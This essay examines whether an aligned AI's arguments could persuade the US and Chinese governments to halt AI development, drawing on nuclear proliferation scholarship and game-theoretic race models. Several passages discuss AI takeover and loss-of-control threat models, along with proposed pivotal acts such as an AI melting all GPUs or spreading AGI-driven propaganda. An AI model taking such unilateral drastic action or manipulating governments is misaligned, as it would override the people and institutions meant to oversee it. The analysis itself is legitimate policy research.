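# Limits of persuasion against states' strategic interests in AI development

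## What persuasion is asked to do, and why states pursue dangerous technology

Some AI researchers and writers expect that someone will eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. They fear that this will lead to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own ends and people can no longer stop or correct them. One proposal for avoiding this is to have an aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, explain the danger so persuasively that governments choose to halt, stopping work on more capable systems until they know how to do it safely. In a more modest version, the AI informs human advisers, who make the case themselves. In both versions, the governments to be persuaded may be racing, building more capable AI as fast as they can because they believe they must stay ahead of their rivals.

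The proposal belongs to a longer discussion of pivotal acts, single acts large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. The usual example is an AI that melts every GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI, so that nobody can then build an unsafe system.

The GPU example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. He explained why he thought something so drastic was necessary in a written debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took a more hopeful view. In Yudkowsky's best case, only a very few developers would have artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for three months to two years. After that, too many would have code that could destroy the world if someone turned its intelligence up. The first developers would have to use their head start to prevent this. He added that no act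 powerful enough lay inside the Overton window, the range of proposals that politics treats as respectable. He used the GPU example to convey the scale of what he had in mind, and said he had no plan to carry it out.

Persuading governments to halt AI development has obvious attractions compared with attacking the world's hardware. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) objected to one laboratory taking such a step alone. He argued that a laboratory with such a plan would frighten its competitors into hurrying, and that it would be safer for many companies and states each to bring about part of the change. Unlike destroying chips, that route depends on persuasion because each participant has to agree, and Critch did not claim that humanity would manage it. One commenter on his preceding post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, suggests AGI-driven propaganda as a pivotal act that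 need not antagonise governments. Another commenter doubts that acting alone would be obviously easier than convincing them. Propaganda would fail a condition set by some supporters of AI persuasion, who would allow the AI to use superb arguments but not deceit or anything resembling mind control.

Yudkowsky has little faith in any of this. In a passage that Critch quotes, he imagines setting GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. He writes that this would be "cool" but that Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later. He had in mind a fairly weak AI arguing with the public and rival developers, so the remark does not show that a far stronger one would fail to persuade a cabinet. But in the exchange with Ngo, he put modelling human psychology "in tremendous detail" among the things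 it would be especially dangerous to ask of an AI, worse than designing nanotechnology. It is hard to see how a system could become incomparably good at persuading ministers without such modelling.

A different objection is that convincing a government of the danger could lead it to expand its AI programme. The government may reason that other countries are rushing ahead regardless, that its own scientists would take more care, and that its safest option is therefore to build the system first. Even a narrow escape from an AI takeover might push governments this way.

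Leading laboratories, policy institutes and governments have since moved away from the idea of pivotal acts and towards options such as non-proliferation, according to the essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. This makes persuasion more important, because a non-proliferation regime needs governments that want one, while a single laboratory could in principle carry out a pivotal act, such as melting chips, without asking anyone.

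### From an argument to a policy

A good argument can fail to produce a halt at several points. It has to reach the person who decides, and leaders hear most things through staff who choose what to pass on. It has to change what that person believes. The new belief then has to change which policy the person prefers, which need not happen, as the case of the government that builds its own system shows. The ministries, armed services, laboratories and companies that carry out policy have to comply, though they may have reasons of their own to continue development. The rival has to stop too, or the halt is unlikely to last.

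If an argument had a 70 per cent chance of getting past each of these five points, given that it had got past the ones before, it would get past all five about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An AI that was brilliant at changing beliefs but had no special gift for the other steps might be certain to succeed at the belief step. With the other four steps still at 70 per cent, the total would rise only to 24 per cent. In practice the steps also don't come in a neat order, because a leader who expects no answer from the rival may never come to prefer a halt.

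Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or wants by argument or evidence. An argument explains or rearranges what the listener could already have known, while evidence is something new, such as an experiment, an intelligence report or an accident. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* argues that a strict worldwide ban has no chance of being adopted immediately, but that evidence of one kind, a powerful AI doing something that terrified American and Chinese officials, could change political sentiment very quickly.

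Threats, payments and enforceable deals are different from persuasion. A threat changes what will happen to a government if it refuses, a payment changes what it will receive if it agrees, and an enforceable deal changes what it can count on the other side to do. Any of these can change a government's behavior without changing its mind about the technology. In practice they are accompanied by discussion, so it is easy to credit the discussion with the result.

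Ukraine emerged from the Soviet collapse in 1991 with more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and by June 1996 all of them were gone. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, describes how the United States and its NATO allies brought this about. They persuaded officials in Kiev that defying the norm of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, would have very bad economic consequences, not that nuclear weapons could never deter Moscow. They also paid to help transport and destroy the weapons. The persuasion therefore consisted mostly of a threat and an offer of money. A trusted AI might well help to design such bargains or check that the parties kept them, but this would not show whether its arguments could change a government's mind.

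### The security dilemma

A government can agree that a technology is dangerous and still pursue it. Political scientists' general explanation is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) describes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No authority stands above states to make and enforce law among them, so each must protect itself. Many of the ways to do this make other states less secure, and those states respond in kind. Jervis observes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states have few precautions as harmless as that.

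Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct. The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew, that in any quarrel Britain could seize German colonies and trade.

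Sincere reassurance does little to solve this kind of problem. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, and he may well have meant it. Jervis replies that the problem was the effect of British naval policy, whatever the British wanted. Promises about the future are weaker still, because leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, so even a government certain of a rival's present intentions would have to worry about the rival's next government.

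Persuasion still has an opening, because a state's strategic interest, meaning what its government believes it must have to stay secure and powerful relative to rivals, rests partly on beliefs. Jervis stresses that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the real one. He cites the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to let the Soviet Union take a lead safely. Advocates answered that if the Russians got there first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how much harm coming second would do, which is at least open to argument.

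With AI, though, warning a government of the danger can also give it a reason to race. Convincing it that superintelligence could destroy everyone means convincing it that superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful, and a government that believes this has more to fear from a rival who builds it first. Whether it would rather race or halt depends on how its fear of the rival compares with its fear of the technology.

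Argument can also add an option that officials have left out. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It compared the consequences if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and it favored building. Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the analysis. A disinterested adviser could easily have raised the missing option, but that would not have been enough to keep Russia out of Seistan.

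### Why states build the bomb

The security dilemma gives states one motive for acquiring a dangerous technology, but there are others. In the 1990s Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged the near-consensus that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet otherwise, and willingly do without them when they face none. He set two other models beside this "security model", one concerned with domestic politics and the other with norms. The differences matter to anyone who hopes to talk a government out of a programme, because an argument that addresses one motive can leave the others untouched.

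In the security model, nuclear weapons spread by a chain reaction, because each new arsenal threatens a neighbour, which then needs its own unless a nuclear ally will protect it. In August 1945 Stalin reportedly told the heads of the Soviet programme that Hiroshima had shaken the world and destroyed the balance, and that a bomb would "remove a great danger from us". Lecturing him on the weapon's horror would have been useless, because he wanted it for its destructive power. Under this model, persuasion could still work through arguments about threats, such as that a rival is weaker or less hostile than it looks, that an ally's guarantee will hold, or that the rival will abstain if the state does. The NPT is useful on this view because a state will give up the bomb only if its neighbours do the same, and the treaty gives it some confidence that they are doing so and advance warning if they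 stop. Sagan notes that, by the same logic, American policy can slow the spread of nuclear weapons but never end it.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that helps persuasion. A nuclear arsenal does not attack its owner by itself, whereas loss of control of an AI system would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. A government convinced of this would see its own programme as a security threat. But it would also have to be convinced that its engineers could not manage the risk, and engineers tend to say that they can.

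Sagan's domestic politics model explains nuclear weapons programmes by the interests of people inside the state. Officials in the nuclear laboratories want money, prestige and interesting work; parts of the armed forces want the weapon for their own branch; politicians want votes. A coalition of these people can push a programme through by controlling what the leadership hears. In this account, supporters want the weapon first and use foreign threats as opportunities to win approval for it. India, whose first test came ten years after China's, is Sagan's leading case.

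South Africa's nuclear history can be explained in more than one way. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his country had built its six weapons against Soviet expansion, and in particular against the Cuban forces that arrived in Angola from 1975, and that the end of the Cold War had made them unnecessary. This explanation fits the security model, but Sagan's review of the dates casts doubt on it. Research on nuclear explosives began in 1971 on the authority of the Minister of Mines, a scale model was tested in May 1974, and the prime minister approved the building of devices later that year, all before the Cubans came. Nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, and his government burned the programme's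 records before it disclosed the programme. Sagan reads this as a sign that the government feared what the African National Congress, or perhaps white extremists, might do with the bomb.

When domestic interests drive a programme, the useful arguments are those that strengthen its opponents at home. Sagan suggests giving these opponents accurate estimates of the financial cost, environmental damage and accident risk of nuclear weapons. He also values the NPT for creating officials in foreign and defence ministries whose careers depend on it, and who can therefore argue against the bomb from inside the government. Several of his other suggestions are in effect payments, such as research grants and new jobs for weapons scientists. He tells American policymakers to keep their expectations modest, since they can't influence most of the factors that decide the outcome. An AI that advised only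 the head of government would be talking to one member of the coalition, and perhaps to the one whom the rest keep least informed.

In the norms model, weapons are symbols. Leaders of small, poor countries keep unprofitable national airlines because they believe that a modern state has one, and a bomb can serve the same purpose. Sagan's example is France, where the prime minister started secret nuclear weapons research in December 1954 and money for a prototype followed in May 1955. Both came before the humiliation of Suez in 1956, which is usually said to have turned the French to nuclear weapons by showing that they could not rely on the United States. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and others faced much the same Soviet threat but did not build a bomb. After a strategist sent him a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important issue was whether France would remain France.

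A government that wants a technology for prestige will not be swayed by proof that it adds nothing to national security. It might listen to an argument about what respectable countries do, and Sagan thinks the NPT changed what counted as respectable. Testing a nuclear weapon brought a country prestige in the 1960s, but by the 1990s it associated the country with Iraq and North Korea, and Ukrainian officials said openly that renouncing the weapons was the better way to raise their standing. However, Sagan also writes that norms spread by power and coercion, "and not by the strength of ideas alone". Religious and liberal opposition to slavery mattered a great deal, but it took the Union army and the British navy to make abolition an international rule.

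Sagan concedes that the security model explains the largest number of cases, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan, but argues that it does not explain every case. He also criticises the evidence that scholars use for it. They either rely on what leaders say about their own motives, although leaders have every reason to claim that they served the national interest, or start from a decision to build and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. Anyone trying to persuade a government faces the same problem, since the reasons it gives for its AI programme may not be the reasons that keep the programme going.

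### Farago's reply

Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that domestic politics and norms play a significant part but cannot replace security as an explanation, and that underlying security concerns shape both. He reinterprets each of Sagan's cases in terms of security. The South African military took over the programme and had the device redesigned after the communist threat appeared. Argentina abandoned its programme after its military junta fell, but defeat by Britain in the Falklands had helped bring down the junta, and the change of regime then eased Argentina's foreign relations. Ukraine gave up its weapons only after it received security assurances in an international document, as its government had insisted. Democracy does not guarantee restraint either. In an April 2023 poll, more than 56 per cent of South Koreans wanted their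 country to have its own nuclear weapons.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Farago says security motivated de Klerk's government when it destroyed its bombs to keep them from domestic opponents, and North Korea's rulers when they tried to save themselves from economic collapse. If security covers both cases, it could explain almost any decision, and Sagan's objection to working backwards from the decision fully applies.

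Ayatollah Khomeini regarded nuclear weapons as contrary to Islam. On taking power in Iran in 1979, he froze the Shah's reactor contracts and cut the atomic energy organisation so severely that many of its scientists left the country. During the war that followed with Iraq, Iraq used chemical weapons and the great powers kept helping it. In 1984, with Khomeini still supreme leader, Iran resumed its nuclear programme. In October 1988 Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told the Revolutionary Guard that in a serious war "the moral teachings of the world are not very effective". Iran resumed the programme even though its most powerful man already held the conviction that a campaign against nuclear weapons would have tried to give him.

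North Korea went the other way in 1994, when Kim Jong-il agreed to freeze his nuclear programme and eventually dismantle it, despite resistance from his generals and the official ideology of self-reliance. He had lost Soviet support, his economy was failing, and Washington was offering reactors, sanctions relief and security guarantees. Farago's account contains no sign that anyone had changed Kim's mind about the value of nuclear weapons, and when the deal began to break down in the late 1990s, he secretly resumed building them.

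## What the American and Chinese governments want from AI

The American government has stated its aims in AI openly. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published a policy titled "Winning the Race". Ford (2025) reported in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the policy treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. In a quotation at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

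The plan mixes several reasons for seeking dominance. Its opening lines, which Asia Times quotes, promise "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem". The web page that introduces the plan, the White House's *AI Action Plan*, has "security" in place of "military". The economic purpose gets more attention. The country with the largest ecosystem will supposedly set global standards, and when the White House (2025) announced the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted the world to keep running on American technology. The plan also appeals to national prestige by comparing AI development to the space race, which the United States won, and presenting another win as necessary. Trump has since summarized the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

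Warnings about loss of control are a central objection to any plan to build a superintelligence that could defeat every army. They apply much less to a plan to sell American chips and software abroad and build an ecosystem of companies and customers around them, which a government could pursue without anyone training a superintelligence.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has asked for something closer to a race to superintelligence. Congress created it in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024 it made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the top one concerned artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated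 to racing to and acquiring" this capability. The commissioners also called the two countries "neck and neck", but they were describing emerging technologies in general. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, in The Decoder, quotes the rest of the sentence, which says that either country may lead depending on the technology.

China's published goals also include both economic growth and international prestige. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a December 2025 article in *Nature* on China's plan to lead the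 world in AI regulation. Leading on regulation would also bring prestige, and a government can pursue it while its companies build AI as quickly as they can.

The economic side of China's policy is easiest to see in its factories. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese firms use open models, which anyone can download and run, across manufacturing, where they generate industrial data that competitors do not have. Because open models need less computing power to deploy, this advantage depends less and less on having the best chips. On the military side, the Commission's 2026 annual report found that the People's Liberation Army was actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The Commission exists to look for threats from China, so its findings need some caution. Even taken at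 face value, they show China's army seeking better weapons and its industry seeking better factories, goals that many governments have without any thought of superintelligence.

### What chip sales reveal about motive

Sagan warned against inferring governments' motives from their speeches, but export controls offer a way to check the American government's motives. The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced AI chips that developers need in enormous numbers to train leading models. A government that feared a Chinese superintelligence above everything else would probably keep those controls as tight as it could.

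Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. On the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump also signed an order to promote exports of American AI technology. An official could defend the chip sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which is close to what Rubio said he wanted. That would be a reason to sell chips to a commercial rival, but it would be a strange policy if officials thought China might soon use the chips to take over the world.

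Other parts of the American government want tighter limits on China's access to chips. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and the Commerce Department has issued a rule to block this. It acted after the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and members of Congress complained that it was doing too little to stop chips reaching China. The US-China Commission had already proposed in 2025 that America rent China access to controlled chips through the cloud, with compulsory tracking, instead of selling them, as The Tribune reported in *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

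Tight export controls would not prove that Washington was racing, because a government can try to slow its rival either to win or to gain time to be careful. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its models, several analysts recommended stricter export controls as an alternative to speeding up American development.

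### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the strongest argument for racing they can construct, then attack it. They define a state as racing when its main goal in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. They add that a race needs a finishing line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. The White House's contest for the largest AI ecosystem has no finishing line, so it is hardly a race by that standard, although they cite the Action Plan as an example of racing talk.

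The argument first assumes that AGI is feasible soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not challenge this assumption, but it is open to question. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many researchers now expect this within a decade. A government that thought AGI was far off would see little reason to hurry its development, and probably little reason to halt it.

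The argument also assumes that whoever controls AGI alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how this is supposed to happen. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses these systems to invent weapons and defences, perhaps including a missile shield that would make nuclear retaliation useless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of racing, thought a lead of a few months might be decisive.

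Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this assumption. They argue that the advantage may depend on being many steps ahead, and that a large lead is hard to keep. Competitors can copy a leading model's behaviour by using it, or steal the model. On a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers, they put AI companies at about two or three. A rival that saw itself losing could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Very rapid self-improvement would make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. They acknowledge that these arguments are not conclusive, since better algorithms might let a leader pull away and AI might improve defences against theft.

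They accept the next assumption, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets this advantage. It is hard to dispute if the advantage is as large as claimed. But they object that the winner could not use its power freely, because even an AI that obeyed its makers could fall into malicious hands, provoke a preventive war or gradually take over decisions that people used to make.

The remaining assumption is that a rival is already racing or probably will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no race is under way, that if one side races the other is more likely to, and that a government worried about a rival can also turn to deterrence or agreements. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is ever in that position.

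Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so slowing development would help them little. Critics reply that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Treaties and laws also take time, and research on AI models cannot produce them by itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the dispute in numbers, of which they say only the order matters.

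| What happens | Value to one state, on the case for racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the case for racing, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. In the last column, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, since it does equally well if its rival holds back and better, by 1 to 0, if its rival races. To give a state a positive reason for restraint, racing alone has to be worth less than 3, the value of mutual restraint.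 Their own arguments could justify a lower value, because a state that hurries can lose control of its AI even when its rival isn't racing, but they apply the dangers only to the case where both race.

Even a government fully persuaded not to race might not halt AI development. It could keep building more capable AI at a more careful pace.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of the case for racing and tries to show that they count against it. In its account, a state gains a decisive advantage only if superintelligence arrives in a sudden leap and undermines nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or step in before it was too late. But a nuclear-armed rival would be most alarmed by the prospect of a sudden leap, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

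The United States could avoid a Chinese attack on its AI project if China had not noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but the electricity use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Katzke and Futerman see a further problem in espionage. If China can steal the work, the American project helps China keep pace, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

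The same leap makes loss of control both more likely and worse. Control methods would have to work on systems far more capable than the ones they were designed for, with almost no time to develop new methods, and a system that escaped would by assumption be able to defeat any army. Finally, an American victory would put this power in the hands of a few officials or company leaders, who could use it against their own country's institutions. The usual reason for beating China is to protect democracy, so Katzke and Futerman consider this a third way the race could defeat its purpose.

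They conclude that the game resembles what they call a trust dilemma, more often known as an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. But they also give an example in which a government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. Suppose Washington is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, with results that it considers just as bad, so it will build. Its decision would change only if the 20 per cent fell below 10, which an agreement that both sides could verify might achieve, or if Washington became convinced that its own risk was more than twice what it had thought.

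The danger of war may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what still looked like harmless research, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They do not rule out an attack, given the risks Washington took over missiles in Cuba. A larger limitation is that the argument matters only to people who believe superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. An official who wants AI for exports, or who expects an ordinary military lead, gets no particular reason from it to stop. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the main American aim in late 2024 was a general technological lead over China, which need not include a race to superintelligence.

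### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not "obviously talking or behaving", at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had pointed to how little governments were investing in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. Both papers rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these actors believe the story, that others may be exaggerating it, and that much of the lobbying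 comes from technology companies.

The two papers are not fully independent, since two of the three people who wrote the later one also wrote the earlier one. There is also evidence on the other side. In early 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan in finance over five years, and Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The head of Alibaba has called AGI his company's main objective. None of this amounts to a state programme to build superintelligence, and one on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. Western observers have also tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. It seems fair to say that China wants to be strong in AI but has not been shown to be racing for superintelligence. It is less clear what its leaders would do if they thought superintelligence was near.

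*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) traces the competition between the United States and China to the security dilemma, which leads states to guard their relative power whatever either side intends. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic strength will depend on how many chips it has to run them, so even a government that has never thought about superintelligence will compete for chips and better models. China's recent conduct also gives Washington little reason to relax. *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* (Gertz) describes the Commission's 2026 findings that Beijing continued cyber operations against American infrastructure and prepared its forces for a possible invasion of Taiwan, even while the two presidents were holding summits.

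The case for racing never depended on China already racing. In 2024, Aschenbrenner warned of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised for AGI. If a few months' lead could be decisive, waiting for proof that China had mobilised might mean waiting too long. This is a strong reply to the claim that there is nothing to fear from China, but a weaker argument for trying to win. Hendrycks and colleagues do not use it to argue for trying to win. They expect any bid for a "strategic monopoly" to provoke sabotage, and want the great powers to deter one another from making one.

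### If the fear is mistaken

If American policy rests partly on a mistaken view of China, persuasion could work by correcting that specific mistake. American scientists hurried to build the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, though Germany was never close to building it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that any government AGI project make a serious intelligence effort to find out how far China has got, by monitoring data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, and the most important laboratories and researchers. A trusted AI could be very good at assembling such evidence, and officials might accept a new estimate of Chinese computing power more readily than a new theory of what AI will do.

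But the news that China is not racing does not by itself give Washington a reason to stop. In the first column of the table, racing alone is the best outcome. A government that believed in the decisive advantage, and trusted its engineers to keep control, could conclude from the news that it was going to win. The news would favour restraint only if the government also believed in the danger. Rendall and colleagues also fear that talk of a race could push China into one, which would make the news out of date. And the news would make little difference to officials who mainly care about American exports or prestige.

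Beijing would need reassuring too, and it has better grounds for suspicion. Its officials can read a plan titled "Winning the Race" and an essay, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, in which Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, hopes that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An adviser trying to convince them that Washington was not racing would probably do best to start with the H200 sales.

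## How a belief in danger changes the choice to race or halt

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and decides how far to cut its precautions to go faster. The fastest team wins, and the precautions it kept determine the chance that its AI is safe.

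Suppose two teams each think losing is as bad as a disaster, and skill counts for as much as caution. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the hostility between the teams reduces it to zero. Full information about who is ahead raises the chance from 50 to 67 per cent, because a close race tempts both sides to take risks.

No team in this model can stop building, even one that takes every precaution. The model must include an option to halt before it can show when a government would rather stop.

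### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or halt. If both halt, each gets a payoff of zero. If one races alone, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability p, and everyone loses C. Otherwise the racing state wins and gains W, while the state that halted loses L. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is q, and if none occurs, each state is equally likely to win. For simplicity, assume that W = L.

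Consider a state whose rival has halted. It gets zero if it halts too. If it races, it can expect (1 − p)W − pC. Halting is therefore better when

pC > (1 − p)W.

Now consider a state whose rival is racing. If it halts, the rival either wins or causes a catastrophe, so the state can expect −(1 − p)L − pC. If it races as well, the possible win and the possible defeat cancel out, which leaves −qC. Halting is better when

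(q − p)C > (1 − p)L.

The left-hand side of this condition is the expected catastrophe that the state prevents by staying out of the race, and the right-hand side is what it expects to lose by letting the rival win.

Suppose that in the two conditions W and L are 1, p is 10 per cent and q is 15 per cent. Halting is then better than racing when C is above 9 if the rival halts, and when C is above 18 if the rival races. The table gives the result for one state at three values of C.

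| What happens | C = 5 | C = 12 | C = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Neither side races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −0.75 | −1.8 | −3.75 |
| Only the rival races | −1.4 | −2.1 | −3.4 |

Below 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Between 9 and 18, it is an assurance game, in which a state should do whatever its rival does. Above 18, a state should halt whatever its rival does.

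The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p or q, and C is a judgment about how many times worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race.

The heads of some AI companies talk as if they were in the assurance range. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, replied "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements don't commit either man to anything, and both were talking about companies rather than states. In the paper's model, a firm races whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profits. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival also stops. A footnote suggests that this may also hold for the United States and China.

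### What an argument would have to change

Under the first condition, with W = 1, a state will join a mutual halt if p is more than 1/(1 + C). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, derives the same rule. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 per cent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, a risk above 1 per cent is enough. The size of the loss from a rival's victory doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses when both halt.

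The essay replies to writers such as Hunter Ash, who claims that mutual restraint is hopeless unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure follows if catastrophe is only about as bad as victory is good. A government that thought defeat as bad as catastrophe would join a mutual halt only if it put the risk above 50 per cent, and would never halt alone. Someone who believes that defeat by China would mean permanent tyranny may be close to this position. To persuade such a person, an adviser would have to argue about the consequences of defeat as well as the behaviour of AI.

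An official who hears a warning about superintelligence also learns how powerful it would be, so his estimates of W and L may rise along with C. If W and L triple, the thresholds of 9 and 18 become 27 and 54. The warning brings him closer to halting only if his fear of catastrophe grows by a larger factor than his fear of defeat.

Which danger the adviser emphasises also matters. Suppose the official comes to think that superintelligence is more dangerous whoever builds it, so that p rises from 10 to 20 per cent and q from 15 to 25. The threshold for joining a mutual halt falls from 9 to 4, but the threshold for halting alone falls only from 18 to 16. If he instead comes to think that racing against a rival adds more danger than he had thought, so that p stays at 10 per cent and q rises to 25, the threshold for halting alone falls from 18 to 6.

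When C is between 6 and 9, this second argument makes each state want to race if the other halts and to halt if the other races. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The drawback is that each state then has a reason to look reckless, in the hope that the other will give way.

### A danger that halting does not reduce

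The threshold of 18 exists only because q is larger than p. If the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or two, a state with a racing rival faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, pC, whether it races or halts. Only the loss from the rival's victory then affects its choice, so it will not halt alone, however large C is. The only exception is when catastrophe is certain, because then nobody wins and the state's choice makes no difference.

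*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is a study for RAND, an American research organisation. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and it assumes that the shared cost is the same whether one accelerates or both do. Mutual restraint becomes stable once that cost exceeds what a country could expect to gain by accelerating alone, but a country whose rival is accelerating always does better by accelerating too. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

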